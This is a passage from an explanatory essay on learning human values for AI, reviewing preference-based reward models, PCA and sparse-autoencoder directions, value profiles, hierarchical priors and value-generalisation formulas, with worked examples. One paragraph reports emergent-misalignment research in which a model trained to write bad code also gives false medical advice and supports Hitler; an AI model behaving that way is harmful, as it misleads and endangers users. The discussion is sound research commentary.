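Researchers can also extract a list from people's choices instead of starting with a theory or a questionnaire. Developers of language models already have hundreds of thousands of records in which someone read two answers to a question and picked the better one. They normally use these records to train a reward model, which scores answers so that the preferred ones score higher. Most reward models assume the Bradley-Terry formula:

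P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. This is Bayesian IRL's assumption about choices, applied to a person with two options. The scores come without reasons, so several groups have tried to work out what people were looking for when they chose.

### From 18,319 choices to 21 categories

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, started with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two language models and vote for the better answer. They kept the 18,319 conversations that were in English, contained only one question and had a clear winner.

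They then gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o each question, both answers and the voter's choice, and asked it for the most likely "stylistic" reasons behind the choice. GPT-4o had to phrase each reason as a wish for more of something and add a more detailed version. For one choice between two pieces of code, the reason was "conciseness" and the more detailed version was "single-line lambda function".

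This produced 4,469 different preferences. GPT-4o grouped similar ones, in batches of fewer than 250, until there were 230 categories. Vodrahalli and colleagues kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the conversations.

| Category | Share of choices | Preferences grouped under it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 48% | 474 |
| Thoroughness | 39% | 414 |
| Accuracy | 29% | 248 |
| Conciseness | 15% | 28 |
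| Relevance | 15% | 202 |
| Engagement | 11% | 237 |
| Innovation | 5% | 96 |
| 14 others, including humour | 1–4% each | 1,053 in total |

The shares add up to more than 100% because most choices received two reasons.

Preferences about chatbot answers are a small part of what people want. Only 0.55% of the conversations, about a hundred, were about agriculture or food, and even those voters were choosing between written answers rather than meals. Asking GPT-4o for stylistic reasons narrowed the list further. If someone had rejected a recipe because it contained pork, GPT-4o would have had to look for a reason in how the recipe was written. Vodrahalli and colleagues do not say who the voters were, but more than a third of the conversations were about engineering, technology or computer science, so the voters' interests probably differed from the public's.

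### What "89%" measures

Vodrahalli and colleagues claim that the 21 categories capture more than 89% of "preference variation across individuals". They compare the list to eigenfaces, a small set of standard faces that can be mixed to reproduce most of the differences between real ones. But they did not measure how individuals differ, which would require several choices from each voter. Elsewhere they describe the 89% figure as the share of the dataset, or of the 4,469 preferences, that the categories cover.

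The last description does not match the paper's appendix, where the counts for the 21 categories add up to 2,752, or 62% of the preferences. The 89% may count a common preference every time it occurs, which would give less weight to the rare ones that were dropped. In any case, the 89% measures coverage, the share of GPT-4o's reasons that fit a category on the list.

A list can cover every choice people make without predicting any of them. Suppose a voter compares a long, detailed answer with a short one. GPT-4o can explain a vote for the long answer by thoroughness and a vote for the short one by conciseness. Both categories are on the list, so it covers either vote. To predict the vote, a learner needs to know how much weight the voter gives each category. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest describing each user by such weights, but leave this to future work.

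### How they tested the list

To check GPT-4o's reasons, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 people in the United States and gave each of them 20 pairs of answers. They told participants which answer most people preferred and asked them to tick every reason that might explain it. One option was the reason GPT-4o gave for that pair. Four others came from the same category, the same topic, both, or the whole dataset, and the last was "other reason(s)". Participants ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" about 8% of the time. The researchers conclude that the 21 categories cover over 90% of real human preferences.

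In the test, participants ticked GPT-4o's reasons much more often than random ones, which shows that its reasons are plausible. They also ticked reasons from the same category more often than random ones, which suggests that the categories group similar things. But participants were explaining somebody else's choice after learning what it was, so a plausible reason may not have been the voter's own. They also chose among detailed phrases such as "short and to the point" and never saw the 21 category names. The low rate for "other" is therefore stronger evidence about the detailed phrases than about the short list.

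In a more practical test, Vodrahalli and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) two small language models on the choices in one category at a time. Training on the conciseness choices shortened answers by about 60%. Overall, the models improved significantly on nearly 40% of the categories. However, training on clarity lowered one model's clarity score, as judged by another language model. The researchers attribute the failures to the training method, its settings and a lack of examples in some categories, but clarity had the most examples of any category.

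Another possible explanation is that "clarity" is too coarse to train on. In the table, it groups together 474 preferences, including "situational awareness" and "visual or spatial imagery", while the 28 grouped under "conciseness" mean much the same thing. Even the meaning of "conciseness" depends on context, since in conversations about computer science it often refers to short code.

*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) sets five dimensions in advance instead of extracting them from data. The dimensions are style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness, and each has five options. GPT-4o picks one option per dimension to explain each choice, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible explanations. A list extracted from data can include categories that nobody thought of beforehand, but both methods rely on GPT-4o to supply the reasons,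 so both depend on assumptions about why people choose.

### Directions inside a reward model

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for the dimensions of preference without asking for reasons. A language model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, 2,048 of them in the smallest model they used. They subtract the numbers for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one:

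z = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)

They do this for 550,000 pairs, some labelled by people and some by GPT models, and apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. PCA finds the direction in which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction can serve as a reward function by giving every one of the 2,048 numbers a weight. A particular user's reward function is then a mixture of directions:

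w = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + kₙwₙ

On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the first direction alone identified the better answer 73.5% of the time. A single reward function trained in the usual way on the same internal numbers was right 73.3% of the time. Other directions were specialised. One was right 96% of the time when the better answer was the more humorous one, compared with 69% for the usual method.

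Luo and colleagues also tested whether a mixture could adapt to a new user. They used five qualities, such as humour and scientific rigour, as stand-ins for users with different tastes, and gave the learner five examples of each. A mixture of 100 directions was right 90% of the time, compared with 71% for the single reward function.

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites this work as evidence that human values have few dimensions. But performance levelled off only at about 100 directions, which is a small fraction of 2,048 but many more than the ten in the post's example. The post also quotes a study in which four components reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training on a model. The two results are compatible if a few directions are enough to improve a model's answers on average but matching particular tastes takes many more.

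It is also unclear how much the directions found by PCA matter. When Luo and colleagues mixed 100 random directions instead, these were right 85% of the time, which is most of the improvement from 71% to 90%. That model had already been trained as a reward model. In an ordinary language model, random directions scored only 63%, compared with 75% for the usual method and 80% for PCA's directions. The two models also differ in size, so the difference in results may not be due to training alone, but the comparison suggests that much of the information about preferences is in the model's internal numbers, whichever directions a researcher picks.

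PCA also doesn't distinguish a direction from its opposite, so Luo and colleagues have to try both and see which one matches people's choices. This ambiguity resembles the reversed reward function that Mindermann and Armstrong describe, and trying both directions resolves it only if people chose the answers they liked better.

Luo and colleagues did not examine each direction by hand to see what it represents. Newer methods try to make the parts of a reward model readable with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses GPT-4o to label the features, which are numbered past 60,000 and are too many to label by hand. One feature responds to calculations and programming, another to privacy, respect and responsible communication.

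*SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from only the most prominent features. Of the top ten for truthfulness, four directly concern whether a statement is correct. The ten include a feature for "WRONG, untrue remarks" and one for jokes and pranks. The jokes feature may help a model spot false answers in a test, but a designer who read the ten features as a definition of truthfulness would wrongly treat joking as dishonest.

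### Why a direction is not a description

A model's direction for "elephant" does not explain elephants, and the same objection applies to all of this work. A direction for goodness shows how a model rates something on a scale it already has, but does not define the scale.

The commenter who raised this was replying to another reader of *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, who had cited research on emergent misalignment. In these experiments, a model trained to write bad code also starts giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler, and often one or a few directions control the change. The reader inferred that a model's understanding of morality occupies a very small part of the model.

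After the elephant objection, the reader conceded that the direction is only a projection of the model's concept of goodness, and that the concept lies in the weights the direction interacts with. But the reader argued that the description of the concept in those weights can't be enormous, because some of these models fit into 8 gigabytes, which also hold everything else the model has learned. The reader expected fewer than ten components to explain most of the variation in how people rank actions by goodness, but offered no measurement.

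The 8 gigabytes are a generous upper limit. Even a thousandth of that, 8 megabytes, holds about eight million letters of text, and no designer will write a list that long. The objection and the reply can both be right, because recording how one person differs from another may take only a few numbers, while explaining what those numbers mean may take a very long description.

Directions are therefore useful only with the model they came from, and they share its mistakes. If a model has learned about respect for the dead only from Greek funerals, adding more directions from it may not help the Callatiae.

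### Describing one person in words

Preferences described in sentences are easier to inspect than preferences represented as directions. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to read some of a person's ratings and write a value profile, a short description of the values that might explain them. One profile mentions a "high tolerance for offensive language" and a "narrow definition of toxicity". A second model predicts the person's ratings of new items from the profile alone.

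To find out how much information the profile keeps, they compare the second model's prediction errors, or loss, when it has a profile, the original ratings, or nothing about the person:

share kept = (loss with nothing − loss with profile) / (loss with nothing − loss with ratings)

If the loss is 0.80 with the ratings, 0.85 with the profile and 1.00 with neither, the ratings reduce the loss by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.15. The profile therefore keeps 75% of the useful information in the ratings. On four large datasets, which covered American political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot conversations and moral judgments, the best profiles kept more than 70%. This is a share of the useful information in the ratings, not the share of people's judgments predicted correctly. In the example, 85% of the original loss remains with the profile.

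Profiles usually predicted more than demographic facts such as age and gender did. The exception was the survey of political opinions, where knowing people's political affiliation helped a great deal. Profiles also improved when a stronger model wrote them. The best came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, so profiles written by current models might keep more information.

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups and gave each group a single profile. With two groups, these profiles kept 60% of the useful information for toxicity and 51% for political opinions. Eight groups did about as well as individual profiles. Grouping worked much worse for hate speech and moral judgments. We can learn little about people from the result for moral judgments, because that dataset treats each of several thousand values, rights and duties as if it were a rater. But people differed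 over hate speech in many specific ways, such as how they felt about profanity or stereotypes. Unless the grouping method missed the right groups, the number of dimensions a list needs depends on the subject.

A profile can also be wrong about the reason for a rating. Several values may explain the same ratings, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may pick one arbitrarily. If the man refused pork stew, the model might write "dislikes rich sauces". But the man could read this sentence and correct it, which he could not do with a direction in a reward model.

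### Asking people for detail

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) collect detailed values by interviewing people. They set six criteria for an alignment target, the set of data that developers train a model to follow. One criterion is that the target should be fine-grained enough to make clear which values apply in which situation and what they require. They argue that people who become parents or doctors develop new values specific to those roles, such as a good bedside manner, and do not just apply a general rule.

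They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and considers part of living well. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to meet an old friend may look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the quietness reflects a value, because being open is just a practical requirement.

By this definition, "honesty" covers several values. One person trying to be honest attends to how strong the evidence for a claim is, another to how the listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether the words feel true to who he is. The 75-country survey found similar variety in what people meant by truth.

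Klingefjord and colleagues tried their method on 500 Americans. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask an AI system, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. A chatbot then asked what the system should pay attention to when answering, and wrote the result on a "values card". After merging duplicates, the researchers had 85 values from only three questions, so a list made this way that covered most of life would be far longer than any list of universal values.

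Participants also judged whether moving from one value to another would make a person wiser in a given context. Their votes produced 100 links between values. About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought the outcome was fair. But before voting, participants read stories written by GPT-4, which the researchers had told to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is susceptible to the model's biases.

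It is also uncertain how specific the cards are. When participants saw cards from all three questions, they chose those written for their own question 38.2% of the time and those for other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. It could equally mean that many cards were too general to belong to any one situation. But the researchers had selected cards similar to each participant's own, which would also bring the two rates closer together.

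### Whose judgments the data contain

Any list drawn from ratings depends on who gave them. To test how much this matters, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's answers to prompts about gender (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, AAAI 2026). Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

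People who rated the same answer disagreed about 85% of the time. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. But people within each group also disagreed a good deal, so one person's ratings could not represent their group's.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on ratings from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings gave answers that were about 3.4 percentage points less toxic than those of models trained on men's ratings. Emotional awareness was 5.0 points higher in models trained on liberals' ratings than in those trained on conservatives', and 4.7 points higher in models trained on White participants' ratings than in those trained on Black participants'.

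These results do not show that conservatives or Black participants care less about emotional awareness. Both groups had rated the answers higher on it, and ratings that are mostly high may give a model less contrast to learn from. The results also depend on judgments by GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but if its judgments of emotional awareness are closer to those of liberals, it would favour the models trained on liberals' ratings.

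How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with a model without fine-tuning.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Requiring raters to agree leaves little data, which may explain much of the result in the last row of the table. Averaging worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one score per answer, as a majority vote does. Unlike a majority vote, an average still shows roughly how far raters were from agreeing. A fixed list that includes only the preferences everyone shares would discard information in a similar way to requiring agreement.

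### What a list adds to a language model

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text about what people eat, wear, forbid and find rude. A current model can probably predict that an observant Muslim will turn down sweets made with pork gelatine, although nobody put gelatine on a list. This suggests using the model itself as a prior:

P(judgment | situation) = Σ P(judgment | v, situation) × P(v)

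Here v is a short description of a person, such as "keeps his religion's dietary laws", and the sum runs over the possible descriptions. The language model supplies the first factor, which contains nearly all the detail, so a list only has to supply the descriptions. Value profiles work much like this, because the second model can use a few sentences to predict judgments not mentioned in them.

A short list adds little detail, but it can help a robot learn about a new person faster. If two or eight descriptions account for most of the differences between people on some subject, the robot can find out which one fits that person by asking a few questions.

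It also makes the assumptions visible. Klingefjord and colleagues consider telling a model to be "good" or "wise" instead, and relying on what it has learned about those words. They think this could work, but that nobody would know which values the model had or be able to ensure that they were the best values, rather than average ones or ones biased by the training data.

A list can also specify which predictions the robot should act on. If the man says out of politeness that he isn't hungry, a language model may predict his words perfectly, but the robot still has to decide whether to bring him food. The model might help with that decision too, because its training text contains many discussions of politeness and people's mistakes. But treating those discussions as a guide to what he really wants is itself a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense.

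How useful the model is as a prior depends on how well it predicts people from different cultures, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly indirect. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues that compared 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' preferences varied significantly less than the people's. This is a reason for caution, but the finding concerns the preferences that models express in their own answers. A model that answers like an American by default could still predict a Nigerian's answer correctly when told whom to predict.

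In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) finds that instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes models worse at adapting to subjective judgments and at matching the distribution of people's responses. Models without this training are better at both but follow instructions poorly. Designers who want a prior over human preferences may therefore do better with one of these models than with the assistant that users talk to. Sorensen also proposes a different kind of training, on more than 40 datasets, and reports that it improves both instruction-following and several of these abilities.

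None of these results shows how much less accurately a model predicts the judgments of people outside the rich, English-speaking countries that dominate this research. The value profiles were all in English, and Ali and colleagues studied only Americans and Germans.

A list could limit the errors of a model that knows little about local customs. Suppose half the families in a town keep a dietary law, but the model assigns a probability of only 0.1% to a given family keeping it. If each observation of the family doubles the odds, a robot relying on the model needs ten observations before it considers the law more likely than not. Designers who know from Brown's catalogue that food taboos occur everywhere could set a minimum probability of 10% for a dietary rule, whatever the model predicts, and the robot would then need only four observations.

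## Priors that work at several levels of detail

Setting a minimum probability for food taboos everywhere, and leaving the local details to a language model, combines knowledge about the species with knowledge about a place. A hierarchical prior does this on three levels. The top level is a short list of items that all humans share, such as tradition or care for relatives. The middle level holds each culture's typical weights for those items and its customs about which acts satisfy them. The bottom level is the individual, whose weights may differ from his neighbours'. In symbols, with w for one person's weights and g for the typical weights and customs of his culture:

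P(w, g | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | w, g) × P(w | g) × P(g)

P(g) describes what cultures in general are like, so it contains the shared list. P(w | g) describes how people's weights vary within a culture. The likelihood also depends on g, because people who give tradition the same weight eat different dinners in different places. Only the shared list has to hold for everyone, so the designers no longer need one list that is both universal and detailed.

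### Estimating one person's weight

Suppose the item is tradition, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the man's culture the average weight is 0.6, and the variance between persons is 0.04. Each dinner gives the robot a noisy reading of his own weight, with a variance of 0.16. After four dinners the readings average 0.2. If weights and errors follow normal distributions, the best estimate is an average of 0.6 and 0.2 in which each number counts in proportion to its precision (one divided by its variance):

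- Culture: 1 / 0.04 = 25
- Four dinners: 4 / 0.16 = 25
- Estimate: (25 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.2) / 50 = 0.4

The cultural average therefore counts for as much as four dinners.

Now suppose the robot guessed the wrong culture from his surname. He grew up in a community where the average is 0.2, and his readings keep averaging 0.2.

| Dinners observed | Estimate with the right culture | Estimate with the wrong culture |
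|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 36 | 0.2 | 0.24 |

The robot's uncertainty doesn't show the mistake. After four dinners, the standard deviation of its estimate is 0.14 in both columns, because the standard deviation depends on the variances and not on whether the average is right.

A robot that treats the person's culture as uncertain does a little better. Readings that average 0.2 are 2.7 times as probable for someone from his real community as for someone from the other. If the robot started 90% sure of the wrong culture, it is now 77% sure, and its estimate is 0.35 instead of 0.4. If it started 50% sure, its estimate is 0.25.

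A gap of 0.4 between two cultures is large for a value as broad as tradition. Language explained at most 17% of the variance in workers' values. At 17%, two cultures picked at random would typically differ by about 0.1 on this scale. Four dinners would reduce the resulting error to 0.05. Specific rules, such as a ban on pork, can differ far more between communities.

The same arithmetic works one level up. Suppose cultures vary around a worldwide average of 0.5 with a variance of 0.01, and the robot has readings from only five people in a small community, each averaging 0.8 over four dinners. Its estimate for the community is 0.62. With a hundred such people, it would be 0.78. The robot can make a reasonable guess about people it has little data on, but the guess assumes that small communities resemble the rest of the world.

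### A test on moral dilemmas

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) built a working prior of this kind in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The model describes the potential victims by 18 features, such as being old, female or a doctor, and represents each choice with a weighted sum. A visitor's weights come from a normal distribution around the average for the visitor's group, which may be a country, a culture or a region. The model also learns which weights are correlated. For example, a culture that values infants highly probably values pregnant women highly too, so the model can use evidence about one weight to estimate the other.

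To test the model, they drew samples of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 visitors, trained it on each person's first eight judgments and used it to predict the next five. Its accuracy kept rising as the sample grew. A version that treated every visitor separately did not improve, because it did not use one person's judgments to predict another's.

However, Kim and colleagues picked the visitors at random from the whole website and treated each sample as a single group. The test therefore shows that other people's choices help to predict a stranger's, but not that sorting people by culture first helps further. The model also learns only the weight of each feature. The researchers chose the features and decided which characters had them.

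Some preferences may belong at the cultural level more than others. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) reports experiments in which laypeople inferred norms from behaviour. The results support the idea that people think of norms as constraints everyone shares and of preferences as specific to individuals. The evidence for one particular model of this reasoning is modest, since the three models' correlations with average judgments ranged only from 0.91 to 0.94. But the distinction fits Miller's case for separating taboos from appetites, since a neighbour's refusal of pork is much stronger evidence about the man than a neighbour's refusal of a sauce.

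### Deriving values from other values

People also have attitudes to things they have never faced, so no amount of watching would reveal them. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, because a scorpion would threaten his health. De Font-Reaulx concludes that a person's more basic values and his beliefs about causes together generate the rest:

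V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

V(o) is the total value of an outcome o to the person, and r(o) is its value for its own sake. The sum runs over the other outcomes xᵢ that o affects. Impact is the difference o makes to expected value through each of them:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs. In the main example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. Suppose she values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks her risk is 5% with the vaccine and 20% without.

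- Vaccinated: −100 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.95 = −5
- Not vaccinated: −100 × 0.20 + 0 × 0.80 = −20
- Impact: −5 − (−20) = 15

If she is indifferent to the injection itself, r is zero and being vaccinated is worth 15. If she dislikes needles by 4 points, it is worth 11. If she is already immune, the vaccine doesn't change her risk and is worth nothing.

A robot can also infer basic wants from specific choices. If it sees Miriam get the vaccine, it can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and so that she would probably like a sick colleague to stay at home. De Font-Reaulx points out that ordinary IRL might instead assign reward to being vaccinated, which would not help predict what she wants her colleagues to do. As in Stigler and Becker's theory, people with the same basic wants can behave differently because their circumstances differ, but here their beliefs can also explain the difference.

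The simple version of the formula double-counts when values form a chain. It assigns 15 to Miriam getting the vaccine and −15 to her not getting it. If booking an appointment determines whether she gets the vaccine, the formula values the booking at 15 − (−15) = 30, twice the value of the vaccine. Counting the absence of a derived good as 0 corrects the booking's value to 15.

A bigger gap is that de Font-Reaulx doesn't say what the basic values are or how many there are. Every outcome has its own r, so the formula lets a learner treat as basic a Liverpool goal or the survival of the tiger, two of his examples of things people value. A fixed list could fill this gap by limiting which outcomes can have a nonzero r. The formula would then let a learner use a short list to predict the weights of outcomes far more specific than its items, but it assumes that the learner knows what "health" means.

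### Acts with symbolic meaning

The formula suits health because vaccines affect health causally. To test it on a symbolic act, suppose that Greeks and Callatiae both assign a value of 100 to honouring a dead father and 0 to failing to honour him. A Greek believes there is a 95% chance that his father is honoured if the family burns the body, and a 5% chance if it doesn't, so cremation is worth 95 − 5 = 90 to him. A Callatian has the opposite beliefs, so cremation is worth −90 to him. The formula therefore gives the right attitude for each group, even though both have the same underlying value.

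But burning a body counts as honouring it rather than causing honour, and this affects where the learner can get the probabilities. It can take the effect of a vaccine from medical trials and assume that Miriam's beliefs are roughly correct, but no trial could establish what honours a Callatian father. The learner has to know the custom, so the formula moves the problem of symbolic meaning into P(x | o) without solving it.

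The formula also works poorly when it matters how an outcome came about. De Font-Reaulx wants the links to be causal, so he proposes calculating them with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *do* operator, which represents changing an outcome from outside while leaving everything that led up to it alone. This works well for vaccines, since Miriam's risk of flu is the same whoever arranged the injection. But courtesy depends on whether the man or the robot set the last portion of stew aside, and an intervention on "a portion is left" treats the two cases alike. Designers could redefine the outcome as "the man chooses to leave a portion", but only if they already understand that his choice is what makes it courteous.

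A funeral's symbolic effect seems to matter to the family beyond ordinary effects such as comfort. A convincing fake would comfort them just as well, but a family that learned of the plan beforehand would presumably refuse it. So besides causal links, the learner's model seems to need links for what something counts as in a given community. In a hierarchical prior, these would belong at the cultural level, while most causal links could be the same for everyone.

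### Why people hold a value

De Font-Reaulx explains a derived value by what the person now expects from it. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, also considers the person's past. One of his criteria for a model of human values is that it should fit people as different as Westerners and non-Westerners, or autistic and non-autistic people. Sezener's design failed several of his criteria. In the earlier version on his blog, xuenay, Sotala wrote that the model must also represent why people hold their existing values in order to extend them to new cases.

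Sotala gives the example of American landowners, who once owned the sky above their land. When aircraft arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Justice Douglas wrote that otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose its operator to countless trespass suits. Sotala suggests that the new rule seemed acceptable because landowners lost little and it made a new form of travel possible.

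A learner that had recorded only the old rule would ground every aeroplane. One that had recorded that owners cared about privacy, quiet and the use of their fields could infer that a plane ten kilometres up affects none of these, while a plane just above the barn roof affects all three. The example is weaker evidence of what landowners wanted, because a legislature and a court were balancing the interests of many people, and some owners might have preferred to charge the airlines.

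Sotala also proposes his own definition, in which values are concepts that the brain forms by grouping together situations that have led to reward, and that acquire a good or bad feeling. Some lose their appeal when they stop leading to the original reward, but others stay valuable to the person for their own sake. Suppose a boy keeps a dietary law against pork to please his parents, and they die when he is forty. If pleasing them was still his only reason, de Font-Reaulx's formula predicts that he will start eating pork. On Sotala's account, he may have come to value the law for its own sake. A learner would have to know something about his history to tell which is true.

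The account may also explain how individuals learn a culture's meanings. Drawing on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, Sotala describes temples in Orissa, India, where foreigners and dogs may stay near the entrance, bathed worshippers may enter the courtyard, and only the Brahmin priest may enter the inner sanctum. To learn how to behave in each zone, a child needs a concept of purity that connects the rules. With that concept, the child may later find ideas about sacredness obvious.

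Sotala's proposed learner would first identify a person's sources of reward and then the concepts and feelings built on them, so it would learn both what the person's values mean and how much each one matters to them. Sotala concedes that the framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and that it doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires.

### Inferring how a person sees the situation

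De Font-Reaulx's formula relies on the person's own beliefs, which a robot can't observe directly. Suppose a man who follows a religious ban on pork eats sweets that contain pork gelatine because he doesn't know what gelatine is. Ordinary IRL would lower its estimate of how much he cares about the ban.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, have the learner infer the reward function together with the person's simplified picture of the task, which they call a construal:

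P(R, T̃ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

T̃ is how the person thinks his actions lead to results. Standard IRL assumes instead that he plans with an accurate picture.

They tested this in mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Solid-looking blocks stood in the way, but some had gaps a walker could pass through. In the hardest case, a simulated walker preferred pink but didn't notice the gaps. She could reach pink without them in only one of three mazes, so in the other two she went to yellow. A learner that inferred only rewards concluded, with high confidence, that she preferred yellow. The learner that also inferred her construal concluded, correctly, that she preferred pink.

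Rane and colleagues then showed the same routes to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% identified the walker's preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three cases. The participants' judgments correlated more strongly with those of the joint learner (0.970) than with those of the learner that considered only rewards (0.757).

Each correlation is based on only four cases, so the hardest one strongly affects the comparison. The instructions also told participants that a walker might overlook the gaps and would always choose her preferred colour if she thought she could reach it. The study therefore shows that people can reason about someone else's misunderstanding once they know what it might be. The researchers also gave the joint learner this help by building in the two possible construals. They acknowledge that a real setting has countless features that a person might overlook.

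This method learns both how much weight a person gives a goal and how they picture the task. Despite the paper's title, it doesn't learn what a value such as "respect" means.

### Learning what a value means

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns first what each value means and then how much weight a person gives it. The designers supply only the names of the values. Experts compare pairs of action sequences and rate how much better one satisfies a given value than the other. A neural network learns a score for each value from these ratings, which the paper calls the value's grounding. The method then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer, from a person's actions, the weights they put on the scores.

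In their illustration, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city and a slightly slower highway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability, the city route totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway totals 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She takes the highway, even though it scores worse on efficiency, which matters more to her.

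The method was tested on simulated agents. In one simulation, firefighters balanced professional caution against saving lives at any cost. After 10,000 comparisons for each value, the learned scores ranked more than 98% of new pairs correctly, and the learner recovered the agents' weights to within 0.002.

In the other, drivers crossed a road network based on Shanghai's. The learner needed 7,000 comparisons per value and got the meanings almost exactly right, but got some of the weights wrong. One driver's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, and the learner estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fuel use and travel time rise and fall together on these roads, so several sets of weights explain the same routes.

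The wrong weights still ranked 95% of new pairs correctly, but they could fail on a new kind of road. Suppose a road saves one unit of time, uses four more units of fuel and is equally comfortable. The driver gains 0.67 and takes it. The learner calculates 0.45 − 4 × 0.15 = −0.15 and predicts that she won't. A hierarchical prior could help. If other drivers in the city had shown that they cared little about fuel, the learner would have a reason to choose the right weights from among those that fit the data.

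Since the simulated agents act on exactly the values in the model, the tests show that the algorithms work when the assumptions hold. For a fixed list, the most important assumption is that everybody shares one grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think this is reasonable in fields such as medicine but accept that it can fail in multicultural societies. If Greeks and Callatiae both rated funerals, their opposite customs would again cancel out, so the learner would need a separate grounding for each culture.

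### The price of more levels

Each added level requires estimating more parameters. In the model by Kim and colleagues, a single group has 18 average weights and 171 variances and covariances. They fitted it to 1,287 yes-or-no judgments from 99 Danes. This gave them fewer than seven judgments per group parameter, and the same judgments also had to determine 18 weights for each Dane. Fifty cultures would need 9,450 group parameters, not counting the weights for individuals.

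Learning meanings takes even more data. At 7,000 comparisons per value, ten values with separate meanings in fifty cultures would take 3.5 million comparisons. This is probably an overestimate, because 7,000 is the number the road simulation used, not the minimum needed. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a value's score is a weighted sum of known features, comparisons among well-chosen examples can be enough, with only one more example than there are features. But the score for "respect" is unlikely to be a weighted sum of features a robot can easily measure.

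People who differ from their group are also at a disadvantage, even when the learner has the group's average right. A man whose weight on tradition is far below his neighbours' has to spend several dinners correcting the robot, while a typical neighbour gets what he wants on the first evening. The disadvantage grows if the designers underestimate how much people in a culture differ. With a variance between people of 0.01 instead of 0.04, four readings that average 0.2 would move the estimate only from 0.6 to 0.52. With a variance of zero, the robot would keep applying the group's average to him as a stereotype, whatever he did.

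A stereotype can also prevent the robot from collecting evidence that the stereotype is wrong. The table of estimates assumes that the robot gets the readings whatever it believes. In practice, a robot that is sure a man's religion forbids pork will never serve him any, so it won't find out that he left the religion years ago. It can avoid this by asking him or letting him choose from a menu.

All of this depends on which groups the learner uses. Kim and colleagues inferred visitors' countries from the approximate locations of their connections, which would count a Nigerian student in Copenhagen as a Dane. Oliveira and colleagues grouped participants by whether they identified as Latino or White, although gender made more difference to how much they shared. Sotala mentions possible evidence that people permanently absorb the norms around them between the ages of 9 and 15. If so, where someone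 went to school may be a better guide than where they live now.

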